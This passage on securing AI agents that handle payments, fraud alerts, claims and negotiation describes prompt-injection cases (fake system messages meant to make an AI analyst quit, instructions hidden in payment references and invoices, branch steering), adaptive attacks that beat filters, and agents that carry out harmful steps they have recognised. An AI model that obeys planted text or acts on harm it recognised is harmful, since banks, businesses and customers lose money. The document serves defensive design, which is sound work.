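A year later, the attempts were more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program that it links to North Korea with high confidence. The program carries 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and repeated failures, which are meant to make an AI analyst abandon the job. SentinelLABS doesn't report testing whether the messages work.

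The same trick could work against a bank. Suppose a held payment goes through automatically if nobody decides within 24 hours. An attacker then only has to make the agent stop, crash or refuse to read the file, rather than clear the alert. Ordinary software should escalate the alert if the agent gives no verdict.

### Attacks that worked in tests

The demonstration closest to real fraud review comes from Unit21, whose agents check press coverage, examine transactions and draft reports on suspicious activity. Unit21 hired an outside security firm, Doyensec, to attack its platform. *Risk Decisions in the Era of AI* (Perelman, 2026) explains that the software built its web searches from the name in the customer's record. Doyensec added one character that makes search engines exclude a word. The search on a well-known person then returned no bad press, and the agent's summary described somebody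 else.

Unit21 has since fixed the flaw. The character changed the search before the model saw any results, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have been deceived. A person who read only the summary would probably have been deceived too.

In its other injection tests, Doyensec found no attack that worked from start to finish. Perelman credits the design, in which ordinary code selects and prepares the data, and the agent can't write its own database queries or choose which systems to call. This explanation is plausible, but Perelman works in marketing at Unit21, and one firm's failure to find an attack doesn't rule one out.

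Testers have also shown that text in a payment can take over a bank's AI, though they tested customer assistants, not fraud reviewers. Blue41's *Securing a European Bank's Financial AI Assistant* appears to describe the €0.02 Bunq test covered earlier. It adds that the bank already had filters, but they missed the text because it looked like ordinary transaction data on its own.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports a second case, at the testers' own business bank. The testers sent one-cent transfers with instructions in the payment references. When the account holder asked the chatbot to list recent transactions, its answer could run the testers' code inside the logged-in banking session. In the filmed demonstration, the account holder's question repeated some of the instructions, so the attack didn't rely on the transfers alone. The bank fixed the problem two days after the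 testers reported it.

Positive Security points out that the same bank advertises AI agents that continuously analyse transactions. It says these might be targets too, but did not test them. The agents presumably read the same references, and they wouldn't be safe just because customers can't reach them. The British government's *AI Insights Prompt Risks* warns that internal systems are vulnerable as well as public chatbots.

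The evidence is weaker for merchant descriptions and application documents. *Prompt Injection*, a glossary entry from the fraud-prevention company Fraud.net, warns that a merchant could upload a document with a hidden instruction to classify the application as low risk, but gives no real case. Merchants may also be able to mislead an agent without instructing it. PYMNTS's *The Web Is Gaslighting AI Agents and Nobody Can Tell*, an article on Google DeepMind's research, describes vendor profiles worded to steer an agent's conclusions. A shell company could call itself a long-established family importer, and the agent might then treat its overseas transfers as normal. The bank can check the company's founding date and owners against an official register.

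### What small trials reveal

Suppose a bank lets its agent clear alerts on payments below a secret limit between £0 and £1,000. An attacker who can tell whether the agent or a person handled a payment could try £500 first, then £250 or £750 depending on the result. Each trial halves the remaining range, so ten trials would narrow it to about £1. In practice the search takes longer because not every payment raises an alert, but an attacker who controls both the sending and receiving accounts loses little more than fees.

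The bank may unintentionally reveal whether an agent or a person reviewed a payment. If the agent clears alerts in seconds and people take until the next morning, the customer can tell from the delay. A follow-up question can also reveal why the payment was flagged, since a request for proof of address suggests that the address was the problem. The bank could hold every flagged payment for the same length of time, but honest customers would then wait as long as the slowest reviewer takes.

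If the limit for each alert is set at random between £100 and £300, fraudsters can't rely on an exact figure, but the agent may still clear every payment below £100. Criminals already split large sums of cash into smaller deposits to stay below reporting thresholds, and spotting this was to be the first task of Nasdaq Verafin's new anti-money-laundering agent. A bank should likewise add up payments that share a device, address or recipient before deciding whether an alert is small. It should also send some small alerts to people at random, which a later section covers.

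Failed trials can alert the bank. A run of payments at £500, £250 and £375 to a new payee is odd in itself, even if each one has a good explanation. An agent that sees one alert at a time will miss the pattern, so software has to look for it across accounts.

### Giving reasons without publishing the rules

A customer may have a right to know why a bank refused their payment or application. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific principal reasons, and under its regulations a low score doesn't count as a reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The European rules on automated decisions, described in the section on claims, let people contest a decision, which is difficult without knowing what it was based on.

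Under money-laundering law, by contrast, a US bank that reports a customer's suspicious activity to the authorities must not tell the customer about the report. An agent that drafts these reports and also answers customers' questions could break this rule by mentioning a report in a single reply.

Secrecy protects the bank less than it seems to, because fraudsters can learn a good deal by testing the screen. Honest customers don't run such tests, so they depend on the bank's explanation. As with claims, the bank can tell a customer which fact they have to prove, such as their address or the source of a deposit, without revealing its thresholds or combinations of signals.

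Staff should write these explanations in advance, and the agent should only choose among them. Fraud.net warns that attackers may ask a fraud team's assistant to reveal its review criteria. Like the negotiating agents in Liu's tests, a review agent that talks to customers might reveal limits it was told to keep secret, so the bank should not give it the thresholds.

### Letting the agent escalate freely but clear only small alerts

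One common-sense design lets the agent escalate any alert but clear only those of low value. The table applies this design to the 10,890 alerts from the earlier example, assuming that 6,300 of them concern payments under £100, that 300 of those are frauds, and that the other 600 frauds average £1,000. Of the alerts it is allowed to clear, the agent clears 95% of the false ones and 2% of the real ones. People spend 20 minutes on each alert the agent doesn't clear.

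| What the agent may clear | Alerts left for people | Staff hours | Largest loss if these frauds fooled the agent every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,890 | 3,630 | £0 |
| Alerts under £100 | 5,184 | 1,728 | £30,000 |
| Any alert | 1,382 | 461 | £630,000 |

The £100 limit adds about 1,270 staff hours compared with letting the agent clear anything, or £51,000 at £40 an hour. Against ordinary fraud, the limit would save only £12,000, because the agent would wrongly clear 2% of the £600,000 in larger frauds. The limit pays for itself if attackers can get the agent to clear more than about 8% of the larger frauds, assuming that people catch every fraud they review.

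A bank can estimate that rate by taking confirmed frauds and having testers rewrite only what a fraudster controls, such as the name, the payment reference or the answers to questions. The rate could well exceed 8%, since every model in Hashemi Rad and colleagues' simulated shop failed far more often than that, though the task was different and the measure of failure was broader.

If the agent's summaries halved the reviewers' time, as the bank in Omaha reports for its alerts, the extra cost would fall to about £25,000 and the break-even rate to about 4%. But the Unit21 test suggests that reviewers who rely on the summary repeat its mistakes. They should open the original records and, when the alert is serious, repeat searches that found nothing.

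The £30,000 in the table is the most that 300 small frauds could take, but criminals who found a working trick would attempt more than 300. The bank therefore also needs a daily cap on the total the agent may clear, like an insurer's budget for automatic payments.

Escalation also harms honest customers if the bank holds their payments until a person reviews them. Under the £100 limit, 4,290 honest payments wait for a person, compared with about 500 when the agent may clear anything. For someone trying to pay rent, a day's delay can be expensive. The bank can reduce the harm by holding only the payments it couldn't recover later and investigating the others after they go through.

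The agent's freedom to escalate also needs a limit. Suppose the bank lets the agent review the transactions its rules did not flag, and the agent escalates 0.5% of the honest ones. That adds about 4,900 alerts and brings the workload almost back to what it was without the agent. Reviewers with too many alerts will hurry and clear transactions they should not.

An attacker could exploit escalation by sending a competitor one cent with an incriminating payment reference. If the agent's escalation automatically froze the competitor's account, the attacker could shut down an honest business. Text that someone else wrote should never be enough to freeze a customer's account.

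Value is also the wrong test for some alerts. A £20 payment to a sanctioned person can still break the law, split deposits are small by design, and an application for a new account has no amount at all. For these, the bank could let the agent clear an alert only when a record that the customer can't edit explains it. For example, if the customer's date of birth differs from the one on the sanctions list, that is a good reason to clear the alert if the bank confirmed the date with the authority that issued the customer's passport, but the alert should go to a human reviewer if the customer just typed the date into a form.

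## Separating what the agent reads from what it may do

If a bank lets its agent clear an alert only when a record the customer can't edit explains it, the agent doesn't have to judge whether the customer is lying. Researchers have built similar protection into the software around the model, so that even if a counterparty's text fools the model, it doesn't trigger a harmful action. The more familiar defence is a filter that tries to spot attacks in incoming text.

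### How adaptive attackers got past the filters

Since catching a well-made prompt injection is as hard as spotting a lie, OpenAI recommends designing systems so that a successful manipulation does little damage.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work. The automated attacks all repeatedly propose a text, score the result, and use the scores to propose a better text. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack contest.

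The table covers eight defences against prompt injection. Some are filters, while others change the model's prompt or training. *MELON*, described in its title as a "Provable Defense", runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent still tries to take the same actions.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
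|---|---|---|
| Marks where text came from, or repeats the user's task after it | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Screens text with a separate classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

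Against a fixed list of attacks, the first two defences had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had advantages such as access to the filters' confidence scores and plenty of computing power. A dishonest supplier would usually learn only whether the money arrived. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested an attacker that sees only whether an injection worked and has six rounds to improve it. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack, but the improved ones succeeded 28% of the time against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% against one on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This weaker attacker did less damage than Nasr and colleagues' attackers. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the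 agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

The risk also depends on how much of the task the user leaves to the document. Attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent protected by PIGuard succeeded 17% of the time when users spelled out the whole task, and 54% of the time when users told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, the attacker's text can pass as an ordinary item on a to-do list, so it doesn't need to look like an instruction to the agent.

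Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against crude attacks, as one part of a larger defence. But a company shouldn't let an agent make payments just because a filter has passed the text.

### Four ways to separate reading from acting

The simplest structural method is source-and-sink analysis, which OpenAI applies to ChatGPT. A source is any channel through which an outsider can influence the agent, and a sink is an action that could do harm in the wrong circumstances. For an agent that pays invoices, the sources include the invoices and suppliers' emails, and the sinks include making payments, editing bank details and sending messages. An attack needs a path from a source to a sink, so the company using the agent lists every path and either removes it or puts a check on it. In ChatGPT, for example, software checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a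 third party, and if so, either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it.

A second method splits the agent into two models. In a design the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a planning model takes the principal's request and chooses the actions but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. If a planted instruction takes over the quarantined model, the worst it can do is return a false answer.

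The third method is to fix the plan before any model reads the outside text. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, the planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then runs the program, calls the tools and stores whatever the quarantined model returns. The planning model never receives that output, so nothing in it can cause the planning model to add a step.

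Even when the plan is fixed, an attacker can manipulate the data it uses. Suppose the plan is to find Bob's address in some messages and send him a report. An outsider who can write in those messages can supply a different address, and the agent will follow the plan but send the report to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore also labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before each action, software checks the labels against the company's rules.

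Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how labels combine. Let W(x) be the set of people who could have written or altered x, and R(x) the set who may read it. For anything the system makes from both x and y:

W = W(x) ∪ W(y)

R = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If the system combines a supplier's invoice with an order that only the purchasing department can edit, it treats the result as something the supplier could have influenced. Under a rule that only purchasing may determine who gets paid, the system then blocks the payment, even if the invoice looks legitimate.

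### What CaMeL guarantees, and what it takes for granted

The fixed plan guarantees that outside text can't add an action. The text can still influence which branch the program takes, such as "pay" or "refer to a person", but the planning model wrote every branch in advance. The Frontier Model Forum calls such guarantees deterministic because they rely on software that enforces a rule rather than on a model that usually spots attacks.

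According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the guarantee of this family of designs depends on trusting the user, the planning model and the tools. Trusting the user is reasonable when an employee asks for an invoice to be paid, but an employee who pastes a supplier's email into the request exposes the planning model to outside text. At a refund desk or in a claims chat, the user is the counterparty. The company must then write the plan itself, or derive it from its own instructions, and treat everything the customer types as outside text. Installing CaMeL with the customer as the trusted user would protect the customer from third parties but would not protect the company from the customer.

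### Results and cost in completed tasks

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software, with instructions planted in what the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which CaMeL resisted all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design, which lets the agent read results as it works, completed 59 but did not stop every attack. Ma and colleagues likewise found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most for four of their five models.

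Separating the two has two drawbacks. One is that the planning model has to write a program for documents it hasn't seen, which is hard. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by running CaMeL without any rules about labels. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, the share completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models should reduce the drop further.

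The other drawback is that the rules forbid some legitimate tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its rules switched on. It blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as without the rules. Two models both completed 18, which suggests that the limit came from the rules rather than the models' ability.

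Neither figure applies directly to a purchasing department, because AgentDojo's tasks vary widely and the planning model has to write a new program for each. A company that pays thousands of similar invoices can have engineers write one program, test it and reuse it, which removes most of the first drawback. The second remains wherever the correct action depends on information only the supplier can provide.

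### Later designs

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted results from the planning model but lets a quarantined model answer questions about them in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With its rules on, no genuine injection succeeded in the AgentDojo benchmark. Using GPT-4o, it completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an unprotected agent.

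*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks CaMeL's program before it runs. It follows every path the program could take. If a path would break a rule, it shows that path to the planning model, which tries again. This catches a bad plan before the agent has done anything that somebody would have to undo. The check also allows rules about order, such as requiring an approval before a particular action. It can reject some safe plans because it assumes a loop could run any number of times.

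Other designs preserve the labels over time. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, so a supplier's false statement saved to the agent's memory in one run could look trustworthy in the next. MemLineage stores a signed label with each memory, and changing the label invalidates the signature. *SPA* (2026) also carries labels across successive requests.

Protection can also fail when agents hand work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents CaMeL's protection, but not its rules about labels, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agent that read the database and the one that coordinated the work both kept to their plans. But the coordinator's orders to the third agent included a summary containing the planted instruction, and the third agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The same could happen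 if one agent reads invoices and tells another what to pay. The remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels, and have software refuse any instruction that contains text from a tool.

In a larger test with several agents, planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% when each agent had CaMeL, and never with the separate channels. These are averages over five models, and most of the successes came from two older ones, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without protection. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and people found working attacks on all 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. The better reason to trust the separate channels is that their rules don't depend on a message's wording, so an attacker can't get round them by rewording it.

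This kind of software can still contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can miss a secret that a program reveals through the branch it does not take. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs of its security properties. A buyer should ask whether anyone outside the vendor has examined the code that tracks the labels.

### An invoice with a planted change of payee

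Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 200 office chairs. The order was for $60,000. Somebody has added a hidden line to the invoice telling AI systems that the supplier has changed banks and that they should pay a new account. From the employee's request alone, the planning model writes this plan:

1. Get the order, the delivery record and the supplier's bank account from the company's own systems.
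2. Have the quarantined model read the invoice and return the amount due, as a number.
3. If the chairs have arrived and the amount matches the order, pay that amount to the account on file.
4. Otherwise, send the invoice to a person.

The planted line first reaches a model in step 2. That model can't make a payment or edit the supplier's record, and the software accepts only a number from it. If the line makes the model return the wrong number, the comparison in step 3 fails and the invoice goes to a person. If the number is right, the money goes to the account from step 1. The attack fails at step 3 because the plan never takes a payee from the invoice.

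A careless plan might take the account number from the invoice, in which case the labels have to stop the payment. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule for this:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path the plan could take", and "tainted" means that the value depends on an untrusted source. The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from outside text. Their software would reject the careless plan before opening the invoice.

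A company can test this protection by running the same request with a clean invoice and with one containing a planted instruction, then comparing the plans. The plans should be identical, although the agent may take a different branch. An extra step is a sign of failure. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' failed case, the third agent's plan gained one when the instruction was present.

The same rule also stops an honest supplier that has changed banks. The structure can't distinguish a real change from a fraudulent one, so the company still needs the phone check described earlier.

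### Why structure can't tell whether a statement is true

The chairs were an easy case because the company already knew the price. When an invoice is for an urgent repair with no agreed price, the amount has to come from the invoice, so the sample rule blocks the payment. If the company relaxes the rule, the agent pays whatever the repairer writes. The label correctly records that the repairer supplied the figure, but it doesn't show whether the work was worth $900 or $2,900.

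Garby and colleagues' agent can "endorse" outside text, deliberately treating it as trusted when a task requires it. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and pay as it says. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without endorsement, the agent resisted the attack but could no longer do some legitimate tasks. CaMeL's designers had met the same case and placed it outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. Garby and colleagues call it a "semantic limit" of these defences because the agent would have to judge what the text means to resist the attack.

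An attacker can also use false information to choose which branch of a plan the agent follows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work through a screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The agents' plans included closing any cookie notice that appeared. In an attack the researchers call branch steering, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to the attacker's site without adding a step to the plan. A plan to pay a claim "if the receipt looks genuine" has the same weakness.

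Structural defences therefore protect an agent from hijacking far better than from deception. Labels help when text forges its origin, like the imitation email in Choi and colleagues' attacks. If software labels the whole body of the real email as coming from its sender, the imitation inside it gets the same label. But a label can't help when a correctly identified writer is lying.

### How the four roles compare

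In procurement, this separation works best at the payment stage, because the company has its own records of the order, delivery and bank details. Choosing a supplier is harder. If the quarantined model reads all the bids together and names a winner, a planted line in one bid can make it name that bidder without changing the plan. It is safer to have the model read each bid separately and return the price, delivery date and other facts for software to compare. A planted line can then distort only that bidder's own entry, although a forged fire certificate would still get through.

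This separation gives claims adjudication less protection. A fixed plan can stop a hidden instruction in a repair report from making the agent send out customer records or redirect the payment, but a dishonest claimant usually just wants the claim approved. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text is fairly safe to act on, because one bit can hardly carry an instruction. That is reasonable for checking whether an email contains a meeting request, but if the question is whether to pay a claim, a false yes is enough for the attacker to succeed. An insurer should therefore ask the quarantined model for facts it can check, such as the shop's name and the date of purchase, and base the payment decision on the shop's reply.

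Fraud review has the same problem, since the attacker just wants the agent to answer "clear". In the Unit21 test described earlier, no injection worked from start to finish, but adding one character to a customer's name still deceived the agent.

Negotiation differs because the agent mostly responds to the counterparty's messages, and no plan can anticipate them all. A quarantined model can extract the buyer's latest price, and software can decide whether to accept it. No message can then make the agent sell the car for less than the owner's $12,000 minimum. But the agent could still sell it to a patient buyer for $12,100 when $13,400 was possible, without breaking any rule. That loss comes from poor bargaining, which labels don't measure.

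The protection is therefore strongest where the principal has its own record of the facts. A company can sometimes create one, for example by agreeing repair rates in advance, so that software can check the repairer's invoice against something the repairer didn't write.

### Keeping secrets by withholding them

The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal never to give one agent three things at once: private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with outsiders. A negotiating agent has to read the counterparty's messages and answer them, so private data is the only one of the three that can be withheld.

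The labels lead to the same conclusion. If only the owner may read the $12,000 minimum, then anything the agent writes after reading it carries the same restriction. Software that strictly enforced this rule would block every message from the agent to the buyer. Loosening the rule would let messages through, but the agent could then state the minimum in one of them.

The solution is to keep the owner's minimum price in ordinary software and give the agent only its next authorised offer, say $14,200. The agent describes the car, makes the offer and answers questions. When the buyer names a price, a quarantined model extracts the number, and the software sends the agent either "accept" or the next offer, perhaps $13,900. Even if the buyer persuades the agent to disclose the minimum, the agent can't state it, because it was never given the number. In Liu's tests, the agents that gave away their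 limits had been told them.

The agent may still invent a minimum, which could cost the owner money if the buyer believes it. Software should therefore check that any price in an outgoing message is one it has authorised. The agent can also reveal other facts it has been given, such as the owner's plan to move abroad on Friday, so the owner should leave that out of the briefing too.

Withholding the limit from the agent leaves the bargaining to the software. If the offers follow a simple formula, the buyer may be able to work out the limit from them, as in Rani's tests. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in FIDES, where an outsider who sees an agent's actions may infer something about the data behind them. The agent also can't judge whether free delivery is worth a $200 discount unless the software has a price for delivery. This is easy to set up for a used car, but for a contract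 with 30 negotiable clauses it may take more work than the negotiation is worth.

In other roles, an agent can do its job without some confidential information. A purchasing agent that talks to one bidder doesn't need the other bidders' prices, and a claims agent that talks to claimants doesn't need to know the amount below which the insurer pays automatically. The company can give that information to a separate agent or program that never communicates with the counterparty.

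Sometimes the agent does need the secret. For instance, a claims agent may have to read a file containing another person's medical details to answer a question about a joint policy. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a layer of code outside the agent that tracks which protected records it has read and checks where each message is going. A separate model then compares the message with those records and returns one word, "safe" or "blocked". The claimant can't argue with that model directly, and it gives no reasons that might reveal protected information. But the model still has to judge whether a vague phrase gives the secret away, and it could be wrong. Withholding the secret from the agent avoids that judgement, so it is better whenever the agent can do its job without the secret.

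## Limits, audits and human approval

An agent that accepts a forged receipt as genuine will try to pay the claim, even if its software carefully separates instructions from data. Companies have long handled the same problem with human staff by limiting what one employee can approve, checking a sample of decisions and requiring a second signature on large payments. They can do the same with agents, although the evidence that a second signature works is weaker than many companies assume.

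### Hard limits

An agent can't be relied on to stop when something looks wrong. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites on tasks whose last step would do harm, such as booking an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. When the researchers showed agents the pages and asked what to do, those using extended reasoning chose to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. But when agents did carry out a harmful step, they had usually recognised the harm first. DeepSeek-1017, at its default setting, wrote down the conflict in at least 81% of the runs in which it did harm.

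An agent that can recognise a bad payment may still make it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends controls outside the agent's reasoning. In practice, ordinary software between the agent and the payment system blocks any payment over a set limit.

| Limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Price floor or ceiling | Reject any sale of the car below $12,000 | A poor price just above the floor |
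| Cap per counterparty | Pay one policyholder at most £400 a year without review | One person with many identities |
| Cap per day | Pay at most $10,000 a day in total | Steady losses below the cap |
| Limit on attempts | After three refusals, send the case to a person | Attackers who open new accounts |
| Delay | Hold the first payment to a new account for three days | Everything, unless somebody checks during the delay |
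| Second party | Let only a named employee change a supplier's bank details | An employee who confirms without phoning the supplier |

A daily cap limits the total loss only if somebody notices the fraud. If the accounts team checks payments every fifth working day, an attacker who has fooled the agent can take five times the daily cap, or $50,000 in the example. Checking every day would cut that to $10,000 without slowing honest payments.

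Limiting attempts works because many attacks need repetition. With three tries, a trick that works 1% of the time has about a 3% chance of success. The software has to count attempts per claim or per customer, because an attacker can start a new conversation. Honest people also ask again when they have explained themselves badly, so the fourth attempt should go to a person instead of being refused.

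Every limit depends on the data it checks. If the software identifies a supplier by the name on the invoice, a dishonest supplier can evade its cap by changing the spelling. The software should instead use the supplier number in the company's own records, and add up related orders so that nobody can evade the cap by splitting a large one.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a useful order for such rules. Software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. For a purchasing agent, it would block changes to a payee, allow payment of a small invoice that matches the order and delivery record, and require approval for a first payment to a new supplier.

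### Signed payment authorisations

A supplier or card issuer deciding whether to accept an agent's payment can check a signed authorisation, whereas the company's own limits don't help it decide. The signer uses a secret key to create a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed the text and that nobody has altered it since.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses two signed records called mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows a person either to approve the final order or to approve limits in advance and leave. For the 200 office chairs, the second option would work like this:

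1. The agent drafts the two mandates, with limits such as 200 chairs and $60,000.
2. An employee reads them on a screen that no language model controls, and approves them. The signed mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent agrees an order with the supplier, which signs the final terms. The agent then signs a final version of each mandate, tied to those terms by a hash (a short code that changes if anyone changes the text).
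4. The supplier and the payment companies check the signatures, the hash and the limits in ordinary code.
5. They return signed receipts, which both sides can use in a dispute.

If someone persuaded the agent to accept $90,000, the payment would fail at step 4. If the supplier altered the order after signing it, the hash would no longer match.

A valid signature shows who authorised the terms, and the checks show that the order stayed within the limits, but neither shows that the purchase was wise. The same checks would pass an order for 200 flimsy chairs at $59,999 with a forged fire certificate. Others can verify a purchase only against the part of the user's intent that somebody wrote down, although AP2 says the limits let them verify that it matches "the User's intent".

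Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined the stage before anyone signs, when the agent reads catalogues and messages that the signatures don't protect. They identified 48 threats, rated eight of them high in at least one type of set-up, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment was available, so the results show that such attacks are possible but not how common they are. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found the same gap in the protocol's first version, which gave strong guarantees about what was executed but didn't constrain how the agent decided.

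The agent also drafts the limits that the employee approves. A manipulated agent could make these limits too loose, so the company should write standard limits and let the agent fill in only the details. The company should also ask its payment provider who stops an agent from using one authorisation for several orders. AP2 forbids this, but a fooled agent may break the rule, so the provider's software should track the total for each authorisation.

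Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, turns an authorisation into evidence that a shop, card network or bank can check independently. Both companies have contributed their schemes to the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure sign-in. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, expects them to make disputes easier to resolve. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that Verifiable Intent's evidence can be used in disputes but does not prevent a bad payment. It could help a company show that an agent exceeded its authority, or a supplier show that a bad $59,000 purchase was within that authority.

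The card networks' work is at an early stage. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for agents' card payments that would let the companies handling a payment see what the consumer had authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Visa launched a new version of its wallet for agents in November (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on shared "know your agent" checks (PYMNTS, *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework*, 2026).

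Checking a supplier's identity is worthwhile even though it doesn't show whether the supplier is honest. A company can more easily penalise a cheat whose identity it has confirmed, so it has to audit far fewer decisions.

### How many decisions to audit

Consider a claimant who would gain G from a false claim and pay a penalty F if caught. The insurer audits a share q of claims before paying them, and for now every audit finds the truth. On average, cheating earns

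(1 − q)G − qF

This is zero or less when

q ≥ G / (G + F)

If a cheat could gain £2,000 and faces a penalty of £8,000, the insurer has to audit 20% of claims (2,000/10,000). The required rate rises with the possible gain. With the same penalty, a £200 claim needs an audit rate of 2.4%, while an £8,000 claim needs 50%.

Real audits miss some frauds, and some people who are caught never pay. If an audit finds a fraud with probability d, and a share s of those caught pay the penalty, the condition becomes

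q ≥ G / (d(G + sF))

| Situation, with G = £2,000 and F = £8,000 | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| Audits find every fraud and everyone caught pays | 20% |
| Audits find half the frauds | 40% |
| Audits find every fraud, but only a quarter of those caught pay | 50% |
| Audits find half the frauds and a quarter of those caught pay | 100% |
| Audits find every fraud, but nobody caught pays | 100% |

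The quality of the audits therefore matters as much as their number. If audits caught fewer than 20% of frauds, auditing every claim still wouldn't deter this claimant. People are poor at spotting forgeries, so an auditor who only re-examines the same photographs could easily fall below 20%. An auditor who phones the shop should do much better.

Audits deter less when they happen after the insurer has paid and can't recover the money, because the cheat keeps the £2,000 even when caught. The audit rate needed to deter someone who will pay the penalty then rises from 20% to 25%. Later audits can't deter someone who won't pay it, such as a criminal using a stolen identity, however frequent they are.

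When the insurer can't penalise fraudsters, it has to reduce what they gain or make each attempt more expensive. If creating a convincing false identity costs £150 and the insurer caps unaudited payments at £200, a fraudster can make only £50. Auditing a quarter of these claims before payment removes the expected profit, provided the audits find every fraud. For £2,000 payments, the insurer would have to audit 92.5% of claims.

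These formulas assume that cheats know the audit rate and respond to it. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, a study calibrated with data from a large European insurer, found that the best policy was to send claims with certain warning signs to a special investigation unit. The result held when fraudsters could manipulate some of the signs and didn't know exactly how often the insurer audited. But the policy deters fraud only if the insurer commits to it, which can be hard because successful deterrence makes audits look wasteful. A manager who sees 500 clean audits in a row may cut the audit budget, making cheating profitable again.

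Some audits should still be random, because fraudsters can learn which signs trigger an audit. Ordinary software should choose these cases, so that an attacker can't talk the agent out of selecting one. Random audits of approved claims also reveal mistakes that nobody would otherwise see. If auditors check 200 of 10,000 approvals and find four false ones, the best estimate is 200 false approvals overall. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be from about 50 to 500.

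Audits can also harm honest people. A thesis summarised in *How effective is the fight against insurance fraud?* models auditors who miss some frauds and penalise some honest claimants. If an insurer audits 20% of 10,000 honest claims and 1% of those 2,000 audits go wrong, 20 people wrongly pay £8,000 each, or £160,000 in total. Doubling the penalty would let the insurer cut the audit rate to 11%, but honest claimants would wrongly pay more in total, about £178,000.

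### What experiments show about human approval

Many companies expect a human approver to catch whatever the limits let through. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm had 1,053 paid testers supervise a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

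Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so employees guarding their employer's money might do better. But the decline over a session is a warning for any approval queue. The classifier can't replace a hard limit either, because it missed 11% of the commands and attackers have adapted to many similar filters.

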